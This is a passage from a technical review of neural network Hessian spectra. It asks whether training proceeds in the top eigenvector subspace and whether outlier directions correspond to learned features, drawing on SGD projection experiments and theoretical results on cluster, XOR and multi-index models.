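These two numbers are consistent with a layer's own contribution being roughly perpendicular to those from other layers. If so, it makes up about 10% of the squared length of the result, compared with 3.6% if all 28 contributions were equal. A layer's own curvature would be stronger than its interaction with a typical other layer, but much weaker than all 27 interactions together. Numerical noise may exaggerate the effect. In a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters, the average similarity was almost zero and the difference was 121% as long as the full result. Without noise, this would require the other layers to cancel each layer's own contribution almost exactly.

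### Similar directions in separately trained networks

If networks trained from different random starts had the same outlier directions, this might suggest that they had learned the same mechanisms. *Dissecting Hessian* seems at first to provide such evidence. It compares networks trained from five random starts for each of several versions of three image classifiers. The trained weights had no obvious similarity, but the top subspaces of corresponding layers overlapped far more than random subspaces would.

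The overlap was greatest when the number of eigenvectors was close to the layer's number of outputs, for example 120 in one layer of the small network LeNet5. This match is a clue to the cause of the overlap. Each top eigenvector is nearly the product of an output pattern and an input pattern, and all of them share almost the same input pattern, the layer's average input. Most layers receive the output of a ReLU, which is never negative, so the average input is large compared with the variation around it. The squared cosine between the average input and the main input direction averaged 0.997 across the layers tested.

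With 120 eigenvectors in a layer with 120 outputs, the output patterns span the whole output space. Differences between the two networks' output patterns then do not affect the overlap, which equals the squared cosine between their average inputs. Two vectors without negative entries usually point in broadly similar directions. If the entries were absolute values of independent, normally distributed random numbers, the cosine would be about 0.64 and the overlap about 0.41, even though the networks had learned nothing in common. In the first layer, both networks receive the same images, so their average inputs are identical.

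The overlap is therefore poor evidence of shared mechanisms. Comparing only the top ten directions would be more relevant, but the explanation predicts less agreement there. If two networks' output patterns are unrelated, the overlap for ten of 120 directions should be one twelfth of its peak. Even a low overlap would not rule out shared mechanisms, because two networks can store the same computation in differently numbered neurons. A fair comparison would first have to match the neurons.

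Batch normalization removes the large average and so weakens the overlap, as the explanation predicts. The explanation fits the early layers of deeper networks less well because their inputs vary more around the average.

### Larger models and the choice of text

Published spectra for larger language models are too coarse to count outliers, but they show that the outliers depend strongly on the choice of text. *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) measured the Hessian spectrum of a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters on random tokens and on news articles. The spectrum had a large peak near zero and no outliers on random tokens, but several outliers on news articles. The weights were the same both times, so the difference came from the text. The comparison does not show why the text matters, because random tokens have no predictable continuation and also fail to engage whatever mechanisms the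 model uses for real text, and either could explain the missing outliers.

Granziol found more outliers as the sample of news articles grew, perhaps because the samples were so small. Meterez and colleagues obtained nearly the same spectrum from 10 million and 100 million tokens. Granziol and Juarev saw little change when they used 30 times as much data with a 160-million-parameter model.

Granziol also measured Hessian eigenvalues of a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, mostly with ten Lanczos rounds. Some were large and negative, down to about −82,000 on Wikipedia text. This is surprising for a trained network because the loss curves downward in those directions. The two most negative values differ by only about 1%, and Granziol did not correct for ghost copies, so one may be a ghost copy of the other.

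The negative eigenvalues may be partly due to the text used to compute the Hessian. Granziol tested this with Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model whose training data are public. The negative eigenvalues disappeared as the sample of training data grew, but large ones remained on a set of Wikipedia text that Granziol treats as outside the training data. A negative outlier in a language model may therefore indicate text that the model has not learned to fit rather than a special structure in its weights.

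## Whether training happens in the top subspace

The third premise, that learning proceeds along the outlier directions, is about how the weights change, whereas a Hessian spectrum describes the loss at one setting of the weights. The best-known evidence for this premise comes from Gur-Ari and colleagues, who measured how much of the gradient lies in the top subspace as a network trains.

### The gradient's share in the top subspace

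Their networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. For the measurements, however, they computed the gradient g and the Hessian H from the whole training set. They split g into a part g_top in the top subspace and a part g_bulk in the bulk subspace, and defined the top subspace's share as

f_top = |g_top|² / |g|².

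In a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, a random direction would have about 0.01% of its squared length in the top subspace, which has ten dimensions for ten classes. Before training on MNIST, the top 20 Hessian eigenvectors accounted for 20% of the gradient's squared length. After 50 steps, the top ten accounted for 93% and the next ten for 1%. The top subspace's share also rose close to 100% in a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18, both trained on CIFAR-10.

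Computing eigenvectors is expensive, so for a wider range of cases they used a cheaper quantity, the overlap between the gradient and its product with the Hessian:

overlap = gᵀHg / (|g| |Hg|).

The overlap is the cosine of the angle between g and Hg. If the bulk eigenvalues were exactly zero, multiplying by H would erase g_bulk, and the overlap could be at most the square root of f_top. An overlap of 0.96 would then require f_top to be at least 0.92. A high overlap is not conclusive on its own, because any eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue has an overlap of 1, even one from the bulk. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore checked that random vectors in the top subspace had about the same overlap as the gradient, while random vectors in the full parameter space had almost none.

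The average overlaps over the last 1,000 steps included these:

| Case | Overlap |
|---|---|
| MNIST, no hidden layer | 0.96 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers, random labels | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network, random labels | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network trained with Adam | 0.89 |
| Fitting a noisy sine curve, two hidden layers | 0.99 |

Four of these cases work as controls for the search for functional units. A network without hidden layers has no internal mechanisms, a network trained on random labels can only memorize, and the sine curve task has no classes. Since the gradient aligns with the top subspace in all four cases, alignment in an ordinary classifier is not evidence that the classifier is building functional units there.

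Gur-Ari and colleagues also tested whether the top subspace stays the same during training. They measured how much of the squared length of the top eigenvectors at a later step fell inside the top subspace of an earlier step. After about the first 100 steps, the top ten-dimensional subspace changed little, while the span of the next ten eigenvectors changed quickly. Individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated fast inside the stable subspace. If a researcher assigned a function to the third eigenvector at one step, the third eigenvector might therefore soon be a different mixture of directions in that subspace.

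A small step of −ηg, where η is the learning rate, changes the loss by about −η|g|². If nearly all of |g|² comes from the top subspace, a step that keeps only g_top should lower the loss by nearly as much. They concluded from this and their measurements that learning may happen in a tiny, slowly changing subspace. They warned that training on g_top alone could alter later training, and left that question open.

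### Deleting one part of every update

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) ran the missing experiment in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They measured alignment as |g_top|/|g|, whereas Gur-Ari and colleagues used squared norms. The same gradient therefore scores higher on Song et al.'s measure, and their threshold of 0.95 corresponds to a share of 0.90 on the earlier one.

They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a transformer on 1,000 sentences labelled as positive or negative. Once a running average of the alignment passed 0.95, they compared three ways of continuing:

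- ordinary SGD;
- top-only training, which projects each update onto the top subspace;
- bulk-only training, which projects each update onto the bulk subspace.

They recomputed the top subspace at every step, so the projections never went out of date.

With top-only training, the loss stopped falling and in the long run slowly rose. Bulk-only training lowered the loss as well as ordinary SGD did, even though it discarded most of each update. At the switch, the networks still had much to learn, as the convolutional network classified 53% of its training images correctly and the transformer 69% of its sentences. The main experiments used squared error, but Song and colleagues report the same result for cross-entropy and for standard architectures.

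To find the cause of the alignment, they switched the fully connected network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from all the training examples. With a small learning rate, the alignment dropped to almost zero soon after the switch and returned just as quickly when they switched back to SGD. Smaller batches increased the alignment, as did adding stronger artificial noise to full-batch steps. But the weights followed nearly the same path with and without the batch noise, so little could be inferred from the alignment about where the weights were heading.

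In some models, the gradient aligns with the top subspace even without noise. In the two-class softmax model it always lies in that subspace, and alignment without noise has also been proved for some other solvable models. But in the networks Song and colleagues trained with small steps, noise was the main cause of the alignment.

### A valley with noisy steps

Song and colleagues reproduce the whole pattern with two parameters and the loss

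L = ½(1000x² + y²).

The valley is steep along x, which represents the top subspace, and almost flat along y. The loss L is the average of the losses on two examples, L + 100xy and L − 100xy. SGD uses one of the two examples at random for each step, with a learning rate of 0.0001.

Suppose the weights are on the valley floor at x = 0, y = 1. The full gradient is (0, 1), but the gradient of a single example also has a component of +100 or −100 along x. One SGD step therefore moves x to −0.01 or 0.01, while y barely changes.

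At x = 0.01, y = 1, the full gradient is (10, 1). Its x component is now 99.5% of its norm, or 99% by squared norm. Yet x contributes 0.05 to the loss and y contributes 0.5, so 91% of the remaining loss lies along y. The gradient is a poor guide to where the loss is because each component equals the distance from the minimum times the curvature, and the curvature along x is 1,000 times as large.

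Full-batch descent multiplies x by 0.9 at every step and y by 0.9999. Within 100 steps, x is nearly zero and the gradient points along y again. With SGD, noise keeps x fluctuating by about 0.023 on either side of zero when y is near 1. At that size, descent along x lowers the loss by about 0.05 per step on average, and the noise raises it by the same amount. The step along y lowers the loss by only 0.0001, but this gain accumulates, whereas training only in the top subspace would leave y at 1.

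Gur-Ari and colleagues' one-step argument is correct for a small step without noise. It fails over many noisy steps because descent along x only reverses the increase in loss that earlier noise caused along x.

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, worked out which learning rates produce this behaviour for any loss that is exactly quadratic. If an update keeps only some of the eigenvectors, the expected loss falls when the learning rate is below

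2 Σ λᵢ²cᵢ² / (Σ λᵢ³cᵢ² + Σ λᵢκᵢ²).

The sums run over the eigenvectors that the update keeps. For eigenvector i, λᵢ is the eigenvalue, cᵢ is the distance from the minimum, and κᵢ² is the variance of the gradient noise. In the example at x = 0.01, y = 1, the noise variance is 10,000 along x and 1 along y. The limit on the learning rate is about 0.00002 for a top-only step and 1 for a bulk-only step. The learning rate of 0.0001 is between these limits, so a top-only step raises the expected loss and a bulk-only step lowers it.

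Deng and colleagues also derive how alignment develops at a constant learning rate. From a large enough starting distance, it first falls and later settles at a level that depends on the spectrum, the noise and the learning rate. If the noise is equally strong in all directions and the steps are small, it settles at the top eigenvalues' share of the sum of all eigenvalues. With ten eigenvalues of 100 and 100,000 eigenvalues of 0.01, each group sums to 1,000, so alignment would settle at 0.5. If the noise variance were proportional to the curvature, the same spectrum would give 0.9999. High alignment can therefore depend as much on the direction of the noise as on the gap between outliers and bulk.

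This long-run theory assumes that the top subspace grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and the simulations use 50 top directions out of 500. An image classifier has about ten top directions out of thousands or millions. The single-step formula does not need that assumption.

### Where the noise points

Local SGD, a method for training on several machines, provides further evidence about the noise. Each machine, or worker, trains its own copy of the network for a few steps, then the workers average their weights. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) used four workers that averaged after every five steps. The gradient again aligned with the top subspace. Keeping only the part of each averaged update in the top subspace stalled training, while keeping only the bulk part closely matched ordinary local SGD.

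Just before averaging, the workers' weights differed most along high-curvature directions. If the noise were equally strong in all directions, the weights would differ less along high-curvature directions at ordinary learning rates, because curvature pulls each worker's weights back toward the valley floor. In the two-parameter valley, equal noise along x and y would leave the variance between workers about 31% smaller along x than along y after five steps. Dimlioglu and colleagues therefore rely on measurements by other researchers, who found that the noise variance grows with curvature raised to a power between 1 and 2.

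One possible reason for this in classifiers is that the mix of labels varies by chance from batch to batch. A random batch of 50 images from ten equally common classes contains five cats on average, with a standard deviation of about two. A batch with more cats than average pushes the weights along the average gradient for cats. In the simpler networks that Liao and Kyrillidis tested, the differences between these average gradients for different classes span nearly the whole top subspace, so the chance mix of labels could cause much of the movement there.

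Training on batches with exactly equal numbers of examples from every class would test this idea. If it is right, the alignment should weaken. The idea cannot be the full explanation, because the gradient also aligned in the sine-curve task, which has no classes.

### Large steps and other training methods

Large learning rates can produce alignment without batch noise. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, a full-batch step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the valley floor by 1 − ηλ. If λ is larger than 2/η, the weights jump further up the opposite wall at every step. The earlier valley example, with a curvature of 100 and a learning rate of 0.02, was exactly at this limit, which is why *a* kept jumping between 1 and −1.

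In full-batch training, the sharpness (the largest Hessian eigenvalue) often rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there. This is called the edge of stability. Song and colleagues trained a fully connected network with a learning rate of 0.1, so 2/η was 20. When the sharpness reached 20, the gradient's alignment with the top subspace jumped to nearly 1. Even then, training still failed when updates were confined to the top subspace and still worked when they were confined to the bulk.

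Noise and large steps both make the weights swing along sharp directions, so observing swings is not enough to identify the cause. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) proposes separating the two by freezing the curvature and checking whether the training method would diverge on the resulting quadratic. In the valley with the two noisy examples, ηλ is 0.1 along x, far below the limit of 2, so the swings along x would stay bounded and are due to noise.

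The result also extends to momentum and Adam, whose steps do not follow the gradient. Momentum adds part of the previous steps to the current one, and Adam rescales each weight's step. Both make the updates less aligned with the top subspace, but projecting the updates onto that subspace still stops the loss from falling.

For the transformer, Song and colleagues measured each method's effective learning rate in the top and bulk subspaces, which is how far the method moved along that part of the gradient relative to the part's size. Plain full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 has an effective rate of 0.01 in both. With momentum, the top rate averaged 0.007 and the bulk rate rose to 0.083. Adam with momentum had an average top rate of 0.0004 and a bulk rate of 2.66. Methods with a higher bulk rate trained faster, as one would expect if progress comes from the bulk subspace,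 but this is a correlation across methods that also differ in other ways.

### Training without the top subspace

Bulk-only training worked when Song and colleagues switched to it partway through. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, Zakarin and Singh (2025) used it from the first step, training small networks on 5,000 images and recomputing the top subspace every ten steps. With a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, a learning rate of 0.01 and the top ten directions removed, test accuracy was 38.6% to 39.0%, compared with 39.7% for ordinary SGD. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the top 20 directions removed, it was 19.9% to 32.5%, compared with 40.8% for SGD.

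The timing of the switch also mattered. When Zakarin and Singh began top-only training at step 30 on MNIST, the loss kept falling until about step 50 and then stalled. Bulk-only training was slower than ordinary SGD early on. The top subspace therefore contributes to learning at first, but only briefly in this network. For most switch points, bulk-only training eventually reached a lower training loss than SGD.

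Sharpness rose steadily in the runs that failed at high learning rates. In ordinary SGD, the large eigenvalues grew and then levelled off, but in bulk-only training they and the gradient kept growing until training became unstable. Song and colleagues had seen a milder rise, with sharpness increasing faster than usual in bulk-only training. In top-only training, they saw it fall.

A two-parameter example shows how this can happen. Let the loss be ½(100 + 10y)x², a valley whose walls get steeper as y grows. At x = 0.1, y = 0, the gradient is (10, 0.05). Gradient descent lowers y slightly, moving toward the flatter part of the valley. The gradient in y depends on x², so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley, and oscillations along x do not cancel its effect.

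Away from the floor, the top eigenvector also tilts slightly, to about (1, 0.01). The gradient then splits into a top part of about (10, 0.1) and a bulk part of about (0, −0.05). Top-only descent therefore lowers y twice as fast as ordinary descent, while bulk-only descent raises it. At least in this small model, top-only training reduces sharpness and bulk-only training increases it, as in the experiments.

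*Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* (ICML, 2026) argues that the top subspace's main role in SGD is to control sharpness. It derives the average push that noise in the top directions produces. Adding this push to full-batch gradient descent brought its sharpness throughout training closer to that of SGD.

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives a related formula for how far below 2/η the sharpness settles:

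gap = ηβσ² / (4α).

Here σ² is the noise variance along the top eigenvector, β is the strength of the push toward flatter regions, and α is the rate at which sharpness would otherwise grow. Smaller batches increase σ² and so lead to flatter solutions. Experiments with fully connected, convolutional and residual networks confirmed the predicted dependence on batch size.

If the two parts of an update have different effects, it makes sense to give them different learning rates. *BSFA* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with a two-layer transformer. Changing the size of the top part barely affected training speed, but enlarging it caused more sudden jumps in the loss. Tripling only the bulk part made training much faster, while tripling both made it diverge, so the top part limits the learning rate that ordinary SGD can use.

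Zhou and colleagues then halved the top part and multiplied the bulk part by four in two standard image classifiers. After 50 epochs (passes through the training data), these networks matched the test accuracy that the usual method reached after 200. Language models with 72 million and 134 million parameters trained about twice as fast. For these larger models, Zhou and colleagues estimated the sharp directions separately for each block of parameters, from the directions in which recent updates varied most. The speed-up is therefore less direct evidence about the Hessian's eigenvectors than the small transformer experiment is. *DOME* (2025) similarly treats the top subspace as a nuisance for the training method to filter out.

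It is less clear whether the top subspace helps a network on new data. Zakarin and Singh also varied the two learning rates separately and got the highest test accuracies when they gave the top part relatively more weight, although some settings that favoured the bulk did about as well. Zhou and colleagues improved test accuracy by favouring the bulk. Both results could be right, because the first comes from small networks trained on 5,000 images and the second from larger ones trained with momentum.

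### A different object called the bulk

Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, report that training fails when they confine it to "the bulk". They use the word for a different set of directions than Song and colleagues do, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

The training Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the initial weights. It describes how a small change in the initial weights affects the final weights. Training erases a change along a direction whose singular value is 0, preserves its size if the value is 1, and amplifies it if the value is above 1. Belrose and Scherlis use "bulk" for the directions whose singular values are very close to 1, where training leaves a change almost unaltered.

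The valley ½(1000x² + y²), with a third parameter z added that doesn't affect the loss, shows how the Hessian's bulk subspace differs from the Jacobian's. After 20,000 full-batch steps with a learning rate of 0.0001, the Jacobian's singular values are almost 0 for x, 0.135 for y and 1 for z. If x is counted as the only top direction, the Hessian's bulk contains both y and z, while the Jacobian's contains only z. Training in the Hessian's bulk can therefore lower the loss by changing y, but training in the Jacobian's bulk cannot lower it.

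Belrose and Scherlis computed the full training Jacobian for a digit classifier with 4,810 parameters. About 3,000 of its singular values, which form its bulk, were very close to 1. Training confined to the corresponding directions made no progress, while the 300 or so directions with the smallest singular values were enough to train the network well. With ten classes, the Hessian's top subspace has ten dimensions and its bulk subspace has the other 4,800. The top subspace can therefore account for at most ten of the 1,800 or so dimensions outside the Jacobian's bulk. Nearly all the directions that training uses can lie in the Hessian's bulk subspace, so the two results are compatible.

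The Jacobian's bulk is also relevant to functional units. It was similar for networks with different random starts or shuffled training labels, but it almost disappeared when the training images were white noise. Moving the final weights along it hardly changed the predictions on ordinary test images, but did change them on white noise and on images with inverted colours. So the training inputs largely determine which directions stay idle, and a direction that is idle on one dataset can affect the output on another.

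### Learning along a direction and depending on it

In the projection experiments, the loss fell as fast without the top-subspace part of each update. This contradicts the third premise for most of training, though not for the early steps. Large gradients in the outlier directions mostly reflect noise or overly large steps, so they do not show which computations the network is learning. However, exact projection is practical only in fairly small networks, and none of these studies deleted the top subspace of a large language model.

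Even with the outliers removed, learning may still happen in curved directions. In the CIFAR-10 network that Kühn and Rosenow studied, about 900 directions had substantial curvature and only nine were outliers, so bulk-only training would still have some 890 curved directions available. Repeating the experiment with all 900 removed would show whether learning depends on them or on the remaining, much flatter directions.

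The experiments also don't show what the outlier directions do in the finished network. In the two-parameter valley, x reaches its correct value within tens of steps, while y takes thousands. Almost all later progress is along y, yet the loss still depends strongly on x. With y at 1, moving x from 0 to 0.1 raises the loss by 5, while moving y from 1 to 1.1 raises it by about 0.1. Similarly, training could set the weights for an important computation early and hardly change them afterwards, but disturbing them would still destroy the computation.

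The top subspace can also rotate during training. Song and colleagues removed the directions that were sharp at each step, but a direction that was nearly flat when the network learned along it might become sharp later. Many small bulk-only steps could therefore add up to a large change in the final top subspace. One could measure this by projecting the total weight change from start to finish onto the final network's top subspace. A large component would mean that the final outlier directions contain learned changes, even though no single step moved along the directions that were outliers at that step.

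## Outlier directions that match learned features

Researchers can most clearly test whether outlier directions contain what a network has learned by using a task whose features they already know, because they can then compare each outlier direction directly with those features.

### Clusters with known centres

Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral Alignment of Stochastic Gradient Descent for High-Dimensional Classification Tasks*, proved such a match for a classifier with no hidden layer. Its inputs form k clusters in d dimensions, one per class. Each cluster has a centre of length 1, surrounded by random noise with variance 1/λ in every dimension. The network has one list of d weights per class. SGD trains it on a new example at every step, with a penalty that shrinks the weights.

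The theorem applies to each class's block of the Hessian, which contains the second derivatives for that class's weights alone. After a number of training steps proportional to d, the class's weights and the top k eigenvectors of its block both lie almost entirely in the span of the k cluster centres. The remaining error shrinks as the noise decreases. If the centres are perpendicular and the classes equally common, the top eigenvector of each block points along the centre of that block's class.

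In a simulation with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, each of the network's ten weight vectors soon lay almost fully in the span of its block's top ten eigenvectors. The noise vector in a typical example was about ten times as long as the cluster centre.

This result is about the weights, so it is better evidence of learning than gradient alignment, which can come from noise. It is also compatible with the success of bulk-only training, because the ten blocks have 100 outlier directions in total, ten each, and the projection experiments mostly removed only about as many directions as there were classes.

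However, an outlier can point along a cluster centre before the network has learned anything. Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2025), in *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models*, calculated the spectrum for a network whose weights are all zero, which gives each of the k classes probability 1/k on every example. Each block is then (k − 1)/k² times the average of xxᵀ over the inputs x, so its eigenvectors depend only on the inputs. With perpendicular centres, equally common classes and n examples in d dimensions, outliers appear when λ exceeds k/√(n/d). For three classes and four examples per dimension, the threshold is 1.5.

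The k outliers in a block start out equal in size, but early in training the one along the block's own class centre grows while the other k − 1 shrink. This growth is a better sign of learning than the direction alone. Random starting weights can also produce what Ben Arous and colleagues call "spurious" outliers, which point along the starting weights and are perpendicular to every cluster centre.

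### Two labels, four clusters

The task above gives every cluster its own label, so it cannot separate the effects of labels and features. The 2023 paper therefore also studies a version of XOR, a problem that a network without hidden layers cannot solve. There are four clusters, centred at μ, −μ, ν and −ν, where μ and ν are perpendicular. The first two clusters have label 1 and the other two have label 0. The network has one hidden layer of K ReLU units, with K at least 4, and a single logit.

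The theorem for this network has one part for each layer:

- In the first layer, each hidden unit's weights and the top two eigenvectors of its Hessian block lie almost entirely in the span of μ and ν.
- In the second layer, the K output weights and the top four eigenvectors of their block lie almost entirely in the span of four vectors. These are the hidden layer's activations at the four cluster centres.

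The first layer has two outliers, which happens to be the number of labels, so only their directions are informative. The second layer has four outliers for two labels because each of the four clusters can add one large eigenvalue. This layer's block of the Hessian is the average of p(1 − p)hhᵀ, where h is the list of hidden activations and p is the probability of label 1. With little noise, h takes about four different values, one per cluster.

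Suppose a network has four hidden units with input weights 2μ, −2μ, 2ν and −2ν, and output weights 2, 2, −2 and −2. If we ignore noise, an example at μ activates only the first unit, to a value of 2. The logit is 4, so p is 0.982 and p(1 − p) is 0.018. The cluster is a quarter of the data, so it adds ¼ · 0.018 · 2² = 0.018 to the curvature along the first output weight. Each of the other clusters adds the same amount along its own unit's output weight, which gives four eigenvalues of 0.018.

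If we delete the unit that detects −ν, examples from that cluster activate no units, so the logit is 0 and p is 0.5. The curvature of the loss in the logit, p(1 − p), is then at its maximum of 0.25, but it is multiplied by activations of zero. One of the four eigenvalues disappears because the network no longer has a feature for that cluster.

From some random starts, SGD settles on such an incomplete network, which recognizes only some of the four clusters, though this becomes exponentially rarer as K grows. Ben Arous and colleagues simulated runs in which the network learned to recognize one, two, three and four clusters. In each case, the number of second-layer outliers that emerged during training matched the number of clusters recognized. Their plots show the average of each example's gradient multiplied by its own transpose, but the theorem predicts the same loss of rank for the Hessian.

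This is the strongest evidence that outliers can follow what a network has learned. The labels and the data distribution were the same in every run, so label proportions cannot explain the different numbers of outliers. In the four-unit example, the curvature of the loss with respect to the logit cannot explain the missing outlier either, because it is highest for the cluster that lacks one.

The even–odd digit network had only two large eigenvalues, but those were for its full Hessian. The XOR result concerns a single layer whose inputs still separate the four clusters, so it supports looking for unlabelled distinctions one layer at a time. However, the second layer's Hessian block is only a weighted average of hhᵀ, so a researcher could find the same four vectors in the activations without computing any curvature.

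### Directions the network has yet to learn

In the XOR network, the new outliers appear as the network learns. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) studies outliers that appear before a network learns the features. It uses a multi-index model, in which the input x has d independent, normally distributed entries and the target depends only on the components of x along a few hidden directions. The network has to find these directions to learn the features.

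Some hidden directions are easy, meaning a few gradient steps reveal them. Suppose the target is y = z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the input's components along two hidden directions. A large y usually goes with a large z₁ + z₂, so the sum is easy to find. Swapping z₁ and z₂ leaves y unchanged, so neither y nor the sum reveals the sign of z₁ − z₂. This makes the difference a hard direction, because on average the gradient does not move the weights toward it.

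The simplest hard case has one hidden direction and the target y = z², where z is the component of the input x along that direction. A single neuron outputs (w·x)² and is trained with the loss ½((w·x)² − y)². At w = 0, the gradient is zero and each example's Hessian is −2z²xxᵀ. The average of z⁴ is 3 and the average of z² is 1, so with unlimited data the curvature is −6 along the hidden direction and −2 along every direction perpendicular to it. The loss therefore falls fastest along the hidden direction, which can be identified from the Hessian but not from the gradient.

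With limited data, the eigenvalues near −2 spread into a bulk, and the informative eigenvalue can fall inside it. Montanari and Wang calculate how much data is enough to prevent this in two-layer networks with more general activation functions. They let the dimension d and the number of examples n grow together at a fixed ratio n/d, and train only the first layer with full-batch gradient descent. Their formulas cover a single neuron and the limit of infinite width, which they take only after d and n go to infinity.

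After any fixed number of steps, the weights are still almost perpendicular to the hard directions. But if n/d is above a threshold, the Hessian by then has a negative outlier below the bulk, and its eigenvector has a substantial component in the span of the hard directions. Below the threshold, no such eigenvector exists. There may also be other outliers, whose eigenvectors need not point toward any hard direction.

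For the target z² and one neuron, the predicted threshold is about 6.0 examples per dimension with the activation function GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and about 3.6 with another activation function. Near these values, in simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions, gradient descent went from almost always missing the hidden direction to almost always finding it. The proof covers only the Hessian after a fixed number of steps. Only a heuristic argument and the simulations support the claim that the negative outlier then guides learning, over a time that grows like log d.

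The same theory could explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. In a run with 5,000 dimensions and 17.5 examples per dimension, the training loss fell while the test loss stayed high. The neuron later turned toward the hidden direction, and the gap between the two losses closed.

These informative outliers are negative, so an analysis of the largest eigenvalues would miss them. They also indicate features that the network does not yet have, whereas the new outliers in the XOR network indicate features it has acquired. A network with two weights shows how one direction can do both. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, analyse deep linear networks with a penalty of strength β on the squared weights. The smallest has one input x and computes vux. If the average of x² is 1 and the average of xy is 0.95,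 its loss is, up to a constant,

(uv)² − 1.9uv + β(u² + v²).

With β = 0.1, the point u = v = 0 is a saddle where the network has learned nothing. The curvature there is −1.7 along the direction that raises both weights equally. At the trained solution, uv is 0.85 and the curvature along the same direction is 3.4. The negative outlier has become positive because the network has learned the relation between x and y.

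But a large positive eigenvalue is not always a sign of learning. At the saddle, the loss has a curvature of 2.1 in the direction that raises u and lowers v, because moving that way makes the network start to learn the relation with the wrong sign. A researcher who looked only at the top eigenvector of the untrained network would find a direction related to the feature, but would be wrong to conclude that the network uses the feature.

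Ladewig and colleagues extend this to many features, each pairing an input pattern with the output pattern it predicts. As they lower β, the network learns these pairs one at a time, strongest first. In the trained network, the directions with large data-dependent eigenvalues change the overall map from inputs to outputs.

### Strong features in real images

Tests on real images are less exact because nobody has a complete list of the features in a photograph. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) looked for the images responsible for the sharpest direction. The "outliers" in their title are unusual training examples, not eigenvalues.

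Rosenfeld and Risteski trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and recorded the loss on every image. At a given step, they selected the images whose loss had risen or fallen most and sorted them into groups by eye. One group showed planes against a blue sky, and another showed other objects against a blue sky. A step that raised the probability of "plane" whenever sky was present lowered the loss on the first group and raised it on the second, and the next step did the reverse. They call a feature that acts as the sky does here an opposing signal. When they gave the network a plain block of sky colour, its predictions swung in the same way.

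An opposing signal can produce strong curvature even if few images contain it. Suppose 2% of images show sky, half of those contain planes, and the network gives all of them a 50% probability of "plane". Suppose also that changing one weight by δ changes the plane logit by 10δ on the sky images and has no effect on the rest. The loss curvature along that weight is 0.25 · 10² = 25 on each sky image, or 0.5 averaged over the dataset. A weight that changes the logit by δ on every image has an average curvature of at most 0.25.

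The sky weight's gradients from planes and from other objects cancel on average, so the weight sits at a minimum where the loss curves sharply. If the network later learns to use other features to tell these planes from the other objects with 99% confidence, the average curvature falls from 0.5 to 0.02. A high eigenvalue can therefore indicate a strong feature that the network has not yet learned to interpret correctly.

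To link the groups to the Hessian, Rosenfeld and Risteski computed the curvature of each image's loss along the top eigenvector of the full Hessian. This curvature was much larger for the opposing groups than for random images. After the first few steps, the eigenvector lay almost entirely in the network's first convolutional layer. That location is plausible for a feature such as colour, and it contradicts the idea that outliers always belong to the output layer.

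They conclude that the outlier directions are precisely the directions with opposing signals. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they measured only the top eigenvector and grouped the images by visual judgment. Their selection of images is also partly circular. At the edge of stability, the weights swing mainly along the sharpest direction, so the images whose loss changes most will tend to be those most sensitive to that direction. The method can suggest what an eigenvector does, but confirming it requires an experiment in which the researchers control the feature.

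In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) added a feature to 50 of 10,000 training images of cars and trucks. They shifted each of the 50 away from the average of the opposite class by three times the difference between the two class averages. They then trained a fully connected network and measured the alignment (squared cosine) between the average gradient of these images and the top Hessian eigenvector. When training reached the edge of stability, the alignment was close to 1, although the images made up only 0.5% of the data. For ambiguous images near the class boundary, it was below 0.2.

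In a control experiment, the images were moved just as far, but each in its own random direction. The alignment collapsed, so the images had to share a direction, not just be unusual. This is the best evidence from real images that a known feature can determine an outlier direction.

The match was temporary, because the top eigenvector turned toward the ambiguous images as the network fitted the shifted ones. When Kwag and colleagues halved the learning rate at the edge of stability, the eigenvector turned only once the sharpness reached its new, higher limit. So the feature that the top eigenvector matches depends on the learning rate and the stage of training as well as on the features the network contains.

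Among unaltered images, those further from their class average aligned more with the top eigenvector, but the rank correlation was only 0.39. The effects of the edge of stability on different groups also weakened as the number of classes grew.

### From input directions to computations

The proofs cover models with few features. In the cluster model, the threshold for outliers at zero weights is proportional to the number of clusters, so with four examples per dimension, λ must exceed 5 for ten clusters and 50 for 100 clusters. A large network with thousands of features might therefore have many that never separate from the bulk. The proofs also assume normally distributed noise that is equally strong in every direction, which real images and text don't have.

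More basically, most of these features are directions in the input, while a functional unit can be a computation with several steps, such as recognizing a name, retrieving a fact about it and choosing a word. The XOR task comes closest to such a computation, with one layer that detects a cluster and another that assigns its label. But the theorem treats the layers separately, so it does not show that any eigenvector includes both a detector and the output weight that uses it.

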